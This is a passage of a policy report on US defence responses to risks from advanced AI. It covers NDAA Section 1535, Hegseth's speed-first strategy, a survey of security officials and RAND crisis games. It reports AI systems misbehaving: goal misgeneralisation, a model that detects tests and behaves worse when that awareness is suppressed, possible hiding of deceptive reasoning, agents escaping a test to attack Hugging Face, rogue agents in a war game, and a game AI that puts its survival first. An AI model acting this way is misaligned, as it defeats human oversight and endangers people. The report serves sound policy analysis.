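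Parnell's plan has a drawback, since much of the value of Marshall's office came from its ability to study things that were not yet priorities. With its own research money and direct access to senior officials, it would have been a natural place to commission a study of loss of control over AI. The order also showed that little protects such an office once a defence secretary sees no need for it.

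### Comparing the five warnings

| Warning | Who gave it | Main evidence | Who paid for study | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Scientists | Estimates of smoke and climate models | Mainly the Pentagon and the Energy Department | More research, but no visible change in war plans |
| Abrupt climate change | Two consultants | Ancient climate records | Office of Net Assessment | No known direct effect; a later law brought climate into planning until 2025 |
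| Asteroid impact | Astronomers and a few Air Force officers | A near miss and a comet hitting Jupiter | Mostly NASA | A growing NASA budget, with a supporting role for the Pentagon |
| New diseases | Health experts and DARPA's own staff | Known diseases and troops' lack of immunity | DARPA | New vaccine and antibody programmes |
| Revolution in military affairs | Soviet writers and Marshall's office | Soviet studies and the Gulf War | Office of Net Assessment | Strategy and some purchases, though the office's share is unclear |

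Some part of the government paid to study each warning, usually at a cost that was trivial for the Pentagon. Changing what the armed forces bought or planned was much harder. The warnings about disease and about the revolution in military affairs had the most effect, and they shared three advantages: each involved an enemy, whether the Soviet Union or someone with an engineered virus; each led to something useful in an ordinary war; and each had a sponsor inside the Pentagon with money to spend.

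Having a sponsor inside the defence establishment was not enough to keep a warning on the agenda. Marshall promoted the revolution in military affairs for years. He also backed the climate scenario, but distanced himself from it within days of it becoming news. The scenario involved no enemy and had little immediate military use. It was also much more speculative than the revolution in military affairs, which may have been the main reason he dropped it.

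Nuclear winter had a sponsor of sorts in the Defense Nuclear Agency, and it concerned war, but American weapons were part of the danger. Acting fully on the warning might have meant giving up some targets or weapons, and officials had built their careers and their deterrence policy around both. Loss of control over AI presents a similar problem, because the dangerous system might be one that the Pentagon had bought and come to rely on. But Weinberger's caution could also be explained by the uncertainty of the science and his belief that Soviet spokesmen were using the theory as propaganda.

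Five cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The two most successful warnings had all three advantages, so nobody can tell which one mattered most. All five cases are American, and like the Manhattan Project and the other case histories, they are too well known to be a random sample. Moderna's award, for example, is famous because of a pandemic seven years later.

In the late 1990s the Pentagon spent billions of dollars correcting a fault in its own computers, many of which stored years as two digits and might have processed 2000 as 1900. The danger came entirely from the department's own technology, not from an enemy. But engineers could demonstrate the fault in advance, everyone knew when it would occur, and repairing it took nothing away from any commander. A warning about advanced AI would be easier to act on if researchers could show the failure in a system the armed forces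 already use.

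## What official reports, laws and strategies say about AGI

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the idea, wrote there that he was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the US Army on its research priorities. This was twenty years before Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Kurzweil expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He also approved of the Army's plans for smaller, smarter and more robotic forces. There is no public sign that his advice led the Army to pay for work on keeping advanced AI under control.

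### The JASON report

The Pentagon's research office asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the government since 1960, to explain recent advances in AI and how they might relate to AGI. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON acknowledged that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned of a threat to human existence, but said such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

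One reason JASON gave was that AGI was a small field with little money, outside the areas where AI was advancing fastest. Those advances came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. JASON thought deep learning might help AGI only modestly, and saw no sign of a similar revolution in AGI. It also cited a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had found that no machine had lasting goals of its own and that nobody was likely to build one soon.

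JASON thought autonomous weapons were not even a small step towards a machine that sets its own goals, because they are autonomous in a different sense. A South Korean robot sentry could ask an approaching person for a password and open fire if the answer was wrong, but it was following rules that people had given it.

The size of a field is a poor guide to its prospects, as JASON's own history of AI shows. Deep learning relied on a decades-old technique whose broad success after 2010 was a surprise. In June 2017, five months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. General-purpose AI then grew out of deep learning, which JASON had expected to contribute little to it. JASON was describing the research of its day, mostly from academic briefings on unclassified work, and did not rule out AGI later. But a busy official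 could easily have concluded from the report that AGI could be ignored.

JASON's warning about the weaknesses of deep learning has held up much better. It said deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, accountability and verifiability, which matter especially to armed forces. A neural network fits a pattern with millions of dimensions, so people have little intuition about when it will fail. This was a good reason to fund research on controlling AI, even for readers who thought a catastrophe was science fiction.

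### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

By 2025 one of Congress's advisory commissions had called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. That July Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the US Senate. The bill would have required the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" to forecast AGI, watch adversaries' progress towards it and plan how the department would adopt it.

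Congress combined Rounds's idea with a House provision in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape both chambers' versions. Advocacy groups have an interest in claiming credit, and this claim cannot be confirmed from the text of the law.

The final version is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy held by an online archive of AI laws. It gives the committee six duties:

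1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI, and for reducing its risks.
2. Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new kinds of chips.
3. Assess where adversaries' use of AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect future commanders.
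5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including safeguards, people's ability to override it, and the money and staff required.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The negotiators made the committee more useful for reducing a Singularity-level risk. Rounds's text called for "ethical and policy guardrails". The law adds the first duty and mentions of reducing risks and overriding an AI system. But it drops Rounds's definition of AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, officials can more easily decide that AGI is still far away.

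The safeguards must keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess whether people can override AI through technical or other controls, which is close to the problem Good raised in 1965. The law does not specifically address what the department should do about a system that resists such controls, though the duty to reduce risks is broad enough to include it.

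### What the committee lacks

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law names eleven other officials, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the comptroller and the department's AI chief. Together they have the authority to change almost anything the Pentagon does.

The committee's list of members omits the under secretary for policy and the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who shape the early stages of each budget. The defence secretary may add them, but without them the committee would have less influence in those stages.

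Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress also gave the committee no money or staff of its own. They warn that its busy members may delegate the work to junior officials, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements. Even the small Office of Net Assessment had its own staff and research money, whereas the new committee must borrow both to study a harder subject.

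The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Three or four meetings could satisfy the meeting requirement. The law expires on 31 December 2027 and sets no specific deliverables for the eleven months after the report is due.

Congress set 1 April 2026 as the deadline for creating the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had created it or that it had ever met, and no later announcement seems to have settled the matter. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may be working in private. The law makes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, a member. In May he described the Pentagon's AI plans at length to a House subcommittee, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026)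 does not mention the committee or AGI.

In March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to keep the committee on the Pentagon's agenda by asking Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. In his letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggests six areas of study, all tied to China. One is whether AI could become so good at AI research that it produces "recursive improvement", which Good called an intelligence explosion, and gives one country a permanent lead.

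Banks also asked how well the United States could detect secret AI development in China from signs such as power use, cooling and chip shipments. The same methods could verify an agreement to slow down, which Katzke and Futerman see as the way out of a race to superintelligence. In June, Banks urged agencies to consider AI that improves itself without human help when they test advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

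### Rules for the systems already in use

Section 1533 of the same law may affect military AI more than the committee does. It requires a team under the AI chief to develop a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The team lasts until the end of 2030, three years longer than the committee. Congress let the department decide what counts as passing, so the assessments could be strict or a formality.

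The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and it excludes systems used only for research or testing. A chatbot for office work therefore qualifies, but a very powerful model that twenty specialists use to plan cyberattacks does not. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the exemptions may cover the systems with the highest stakes.

Congress also protected some independent testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, unless the defence secretary first sends Congress a certification. Teams that attack military networks are well placed to learn how a capable AI system might do the same.

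### AGI in the fiscal 2027 bills

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made the most ambitious proposal for the next NDAA. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief. Its staff would run war games about AGI, write crisis response plans and define levels of AGI by dangerous abilities such as deception and self-improvement. Within a year, the Pentagon would have to plan how to include the results in its contingency plans.

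Harrigan's amendment addresses several weaknesses of Section 1535. It defines AGI, sets no end date, requires yearly reports and authorises the recruitment of specialists. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or equivalent experience. Every general and admiral would learn about "safety, alignment, and control challenges". But the amendment specifies no funding, and much of it concerns China. It would also have the department assess the value of running its own secure project to build AGI, so an office set up to prepare for the dangers of AGI could recommend that the Pentagon build it.

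It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The bill the House passed in July contains a more practical measure, a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the committee's version also included a framework for putting new AI models into use faster.

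*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that concentrates on weapons and is based largely on language from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The framework stresses human judgment and responsibility. It also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The rules would help identify who is responsible for an attack, but a commander can be responsible for a system without understanding it or being able to stop it.

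None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. An attempt to open Senate debate failed 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected Congress to settle the NDAA and the defence spending bill at the same time, which would tie any AGI provision to the dispute over the budget's size.

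### Speed and imperfect alignment

While Congress was asking for studies, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that put speed first. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, which the department released three days later as its AI Acceleration Strategy, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Only weeks earlier, in Section 1513 of the NDAA, Congress had told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of better security, a question that Hegseth's memo in effect decided in favour of speed.

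Hegseth also created a team to enforce it. Air University reports that this "barrier removal SWAT team", in the research and engineering office, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth named testing and evaluation among the barriers, alongside contracting and data sharing. The team can therefore easily remove a safety test that exists only in department policy, but not one that Congress has written into law. This gives anyone who wants to attach lasting conditions to the purchase of AI a strong reason to seek a clause in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

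The department's research priorities changed in the same direction. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that he had cut a list of 14 critical technologies to six (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). The old list included "trusted AI and autonomy", and the new one includes "applied artificial intelligence". Research managers use such lists to justify their projects, though the change in wording does not prove that the research changed.

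Hegseth's argument is reasonable for many military tools. Soldiers can die when a tool arrives late, and they can correct a mistake in a supply forecast. Stanley told the House that AI systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the Iran war, and had cut some targeting work from days to seconds. His statement gives no figure for how many of those targets were wrong, so it is better evidence that the systems were fast than that they were accurate.

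CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, accepts that the United States must move quickly but explains why imperfect alignment differs from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system usually makes fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, whereas a system with the wrong aim may do more harm because it pursues that aim more effectively.

The paper illustrates this with an AI agent trained to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed this. War produces many situations that nobody tested, partly because the enemy tries to create them.

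Testing is even harder when a model can detect that it is being tested. In some 2025 tests for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it linked to this awareness.

CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI. Commanders will want to give a very capable system access to secret data, command networks and the open internet, but only if they are confident about its aims. If CNAS is right, alignment research would eventually let the Pentagon move faster. In his memo, Hegseth instead puts speed ahead of safety, on the assumption that safety work will always slow the Pentagon down.

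The CNAS paper also warns that demanding safer models could make deception harder for the Pentagon to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If the department rejected every model whose reasoning looked bad, suppliers could train their models to hide it, and the deception might continue without the best evidence of it. A buyer would do better to reward suppliers for finding and reporting such behaviour.

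### A summer incident and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two months earlier, the company had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agents were not the military versions, but a failure at one of the Pentagon's suppliers made such risks harder to dismiss as theoretical.

Defence texts that changed because of the incident are hard to find. The House committee had approved its incident-reporting programme on 4 June, before the agents escaped. Posen's theory suggests that an accident that frightened people but did limited damage would prompt more action. Perhaps this one was too small, or happened too far from the armed forces. Budgets and laws also change slowly, so a response may still come.

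AI company chief executives reacted more visibly to the general danger. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed calls to slow down while researchers and regulators developed stronger safeguards, according to MeriTalk. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were ready.

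Stanley replied the same day that "unilateral disarmament" would be a mistake. That is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, which a less careful rival could exploit. But Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause, which would not be unilateral. The better question is whether China would keep such an agreement and whether anyone could check.

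Stanley also said that American technology companies were ahead and would stay ahead. If he is right, they have some time for precautions. Senator Elissa Slotkin had told the May hearing that China was about six to twelve months behind. A lead of that size would allow a useful delay, but not one long enough to solve a problem that might take decades. If the lead is much smaller, Stanley's case against slowing down is stronger, but his confidence about staying ahead is harder to justify.

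### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September President Trump signed the order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Statutes are exempt, so the committee under Section 1535 keeps its name.

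Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the order took over a term that already had a meaning. Some experts call the new usage "more aspirational than accurate", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). It also makes spending harder to track, because a budget line for "Super Intelligence" could fund a chatbot that fills in travel forms, and a search for the term will return every AI project the department has. An official who wants to study machines far more intelligent than people must now first explain that this is a different subject.

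The administration announced an agreement with the leading AI companies on the same day. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. These include internal tests, an audit by an outside firm and a review by the board. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary. Outside audits could give the Pentagon evidence it now lacks, if companies share the results with it.

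On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael is one of three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on risks including "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

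Michael's part of the work comes closest to a defence duty. He leads a committee on how AI companies should warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force is also due to consider whether the law should require such warnings. Michael already oversees DARPA, the Pentagon's AI office and the team that removes barriers to faster adoption, so he could pass a warning straight to researchers who might learn from it. But he would also have to decide whether it was serious enough to delay systems his own office was trying to speed up.

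Critics doubt that the task force has much power. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models. Clayton hinted at his priorities when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high."

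### What the United States and China said about human control

American and Chinese leaders have made a few statements about keeping people in charge of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

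The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to involve people in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

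These phrases cover different dangers. Requiring an officer to approve each attack could prevent some machine errors, but it gives little protection against an AI system that misleads the officer. China's wording is broader and could include loss of control. Neither government has publicly explained how it would show the other that it was complying. The incident channel may be more useful than the phrases, because a warning about an escaped AI system would give both countries a chance to respond before they blamed each other.

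### Duties, money and words

| Text | What it mainly changed | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| JASON report, 2017 | Expert opinion | Advice only |
| Section 1533 | Duties to assess AI systems | Law until the end of 2030 |
| Section 1535 | Duties to study and plan for AGI | Law until the end of 2027 |
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Duties and the use of existing money | A defence secretary can replace it |
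| "Super Intelligence" order | Words | A president can replace it |
| White House accord | Companies' promises | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Duties to study risks and plan warnings | Set up for 120 days |
| US–China statements of 2026 | Words, plus a plan for talks | No published commitment on military decisions |

None of these texts is known to have provided new money for controlling advanced AI. The acceleration strategy probably had the quickest effect on spending, because officials used it to launch seven projects within months and to change contract terms, all to speed up adoption. The clearest case of an official text moving money towards control is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told DARPA to start the programme that became AI Forge. That plan relied on an agency that already had a budget, managers and a way to pay universities, whereas Section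 1535 gave its duties to thirteen very busy people.

Section 1535 could still lead to spending, because the committee must estimate the money and staff that advanced AI requires. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the task force's 120 days end about two weeks later. By then the Pentagon will have largely settled its fiscal 2028 request. The fiscal 2029 request is the first that the report could influence from start to finish. The Pentagon would normally complete that request in December 2027, when the committee expires. Congress could act sooner by adding money to the fiscal 2028 spending bills, which the new Democratic majorities will write.

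## What national security officials say in surveys and do in simulation exercises

Laws and strategies set out what institutions have agreed to say about AGI, but their staff may be either more worried or less worried than the documents suggest. Researchers have tried to find out by surveying national security officials and by having some of them play through an imaginary AI crisis.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

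*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of that group had worked in the Pentagon. They included former under secretaries, intelligence leaders and retired generals.

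| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human level in all fields? | Median 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will it go far beyond human level? | Median 2038; twenty people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure |
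| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too unsure to say |

The median respondent put the chance of AI escaping human control at 33%, but the answers clustered at the two ends, so few respondents held a view close to the median. The firmer result is that 87% put the chance at 10% or more. The median is also easy to misread. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports it as 33% of respondents expecting AI to escape human control. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, even though half put the chance at a third or lower.

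It is less clear what respondents thought they were predicting. The press release describes a loss of control with "no way to regain it", which would be a Singularity-level risk. But most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 10%, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Either many of them expect AI to escape human control permanently without killing millions of people, or they were thinking of something milder, such as an agent that breaks out of a test and does limited damage.

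The most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That figure is based on the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower range for the risk. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" twice might think the risk is 2% and accept 4%. So only 25 of the 56, or 45%, clearly thought society was running too large a risk.

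When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%. Loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI, tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39%. Earlier warnings to the Pentagon were also more successful when they involved an enemy.

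When asked about AI within the armed forces, respondents instead worried most that it would speed up decisions until human commanders could not keep up. This concern ranked in the top three for 62% of them. People could lose control of a war this way even if every machine followed its instructions.

### Who answered, and when

The institute found respondents through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. As a result, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An Air Force budget officer who has never thought about AGI probably has more influence over a program element than most of the respondents, but was unlikely to be invited.

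The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, funded the survey. Its head of AI and national security called the results a "wake up call". The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The sample could instead be biased the other way, since many people who work on AI policy want the government to adopt AI faster. One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk".

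In the worst case, if everyone who was invited but did not complete the survey would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, the share at 10% or above would fall from 87% of respondents to about 28% of those invited. The real figure is probably well above that, and even 28% would be a large minority for a danger that has no budget line of its own.

The probabilities are rough. For the questions about dates, respondents gave an early, a middle and a late estimate, and 19 of them put the three in an impossible order. Two had apparently swapped the labels, but the answers from the other 17 suggest that a fair number of experienced officials are not used to expressing their beliefs in this form. That is a reason to treat 33% as a sign of serious worry and not as a forecast.

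All the answers also came before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili is sure this and the other incidents of that summer would have influenced the results. If the institute asked the same people the same questions again, it could measure how much a real but limited accident changes officials' minds, which is what Posen's theory requires.

### Low confidence in their own institutions

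Respondents thought the main weaknesses in defending against AI threats were institutional. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The weaknesses they chose most often were slow response (59%), the legal framework (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%).

In the open answers, many respondents said that the government cannot test AI systems itself and has to take companies' word for what the systems do. Some blamed a shortage of senior officials with technical knowledge, which lets suppliers shape policy to suit themselves. Others said that no rule or procedure would ensure that a warning sign led to a decision. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Among the 42 people who took an optional section on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an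 AI system that had exceeded its instructions in cyberspace. Almost half said that it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, a higher share than for any other measure, though they thought their government did it badly.

Their views on speed were closer to the middle. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 2% strongly favoured speed, so few would probably go as far as Hegseth's "speed wins". Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading companies are building. Small majorities opposed the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, lethal autonomy without human authorisation (56%) and AI in mass surveillance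 (52%).

A minority of respondents rejected the whole subject. Several wrote that AGI is not a useful idea for making policy, or that companies define it to attract investment.

### Researchers and the public

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which Katja Grace and her colleagues ran in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The security officials seem much less worried, since most of them put the chance of extinction below 1%. However, their question had a limit of 50 years, while the researchers' question had no time limit.

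The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, fifteen years later than the officials' median for human-level AI. Much of that gap probably comes from the two and a half years of rapid progress between the surveys and from their different definitions.

Neither survey reports military officers' answers separately. The 111 included officers, along with diplomats, congressional staff and academics. The answers therefore cannot show whether officers, who would have to give up a ship or a squadron to pay for safety research, are as worried as the others, who would not.

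Americans' support for AI weapons depends on whether other countries are developing them. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 48% opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked them to suppose another country was developing such weapons. The share who strongly supported American AI weapons roughly doubled, to 25%.

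Officials who want money for AI weapons can therefore expect to gain support by pointing to a rival. The reported questions did not cover safety research, so they are not evidence that the same argument would help fund it.

### RAND's "Day After" games

Simulation exercises add to surveys by showing what people do when they have to choose. In these exercises, members of Congress have mostly faced familiar kinds of choices. Defense One (2026) describes a July war game in which lawmakers faced a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, while analysts suspected Chinese hackers of attacking the ports and railways that American forces would need.

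RAND has designed games in which AI may be the attacker. Its staff had run nine scenarios 52 times by October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. In the standard version, ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. The game lasts two hours and is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players hear a briefing, argue about what it means and agree on advice to the President. They then learn what happened next, usually a turn for the worse, and advise the President again.

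*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to loss of control. At the start, someone has attacked vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers, have begun to take over factories and do not communicate.

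In the first turn, the players mainly wanted to know who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses were incompatible. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and might mobilise forces around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to shut down networks before the AI spread, and mobilising would make that help very hard to get. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

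In the second turn, players wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In every run, players wanted a private channel to Beijing that had been set up before the crisis. They also asked for ways to shut down particular machines, backups for finance, food and health care, and a plan for tracking infected systems, which they thought the United States had never written. In two runs, some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

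Only 17 of the 50 players who made these choices were current or former members of the government, and 11 of those were in a single run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from philanthropists, including several who also fund research on AI risk, though it says donors do not influence its findings.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted the government's support. Players who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding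 with China.

The players all had the same briefing, so more intelligence about China might not settle their disagreement. A president who already thinks the first country to reach AGI will keep a permanent advantage will probably treat news of a Chinese programme as a reason to race. Players who held that view also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures, which would contain any safety requirement.

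RAND has used the same format for other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Three European games, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each had 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In that scenario, criminals carried out cyberattacks with a powerful AI model that the ministers' own government had backed and funded. A second model with few safeguards then appeared, and anyone could download it, so the government lost most of its influence over the problem.

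| Game | Runs | What players lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A quick way to trace the attack, and a plan for shutting systems down |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check whether a claim to have built AGI was true |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Early warning of new diseases |
| European games | 3 | Their own assessment of the model, and an agreed definition of a crisis |

In most of these games, the players could not check what others told them about an AI system, and the survey respondents had the same complaint. The two groups come from overlapping circles, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but the Europeans reached the same point with different players and a different crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the Europeans also saw a remedy in public funding and procurement,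 which would give governments leverage to get more information from developers. Governments would then be steering by attaching conditions to their purchases.

### The AI 2027 game

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, runs a longer game based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI learns to improve itself and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the President, another played the White House chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI advanced at the speed of the original forecast.

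Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI. He rolled dice to set its values, because the designers think nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system chosen values. The AI he ended up with was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The President and the other players then had to decide how far to trust it.

Unlike the RAND games, this one includes the months before the disaster, so players can prevent it. But its outcome depends heavily on what the designers assume about the speed of progress and the ability of governments. In one variant, an unusually cautious American government led an international pause and the humans won easily. When China's government was cautious instead, the AI won easily, partly because China had less influence over the other players. These results help show which actors matter if the assumptions hold, but they are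 not forecasts. Adler also admits that a person cannot think of the plans a superintelligence would, so the game may make the AI too easy to beat.

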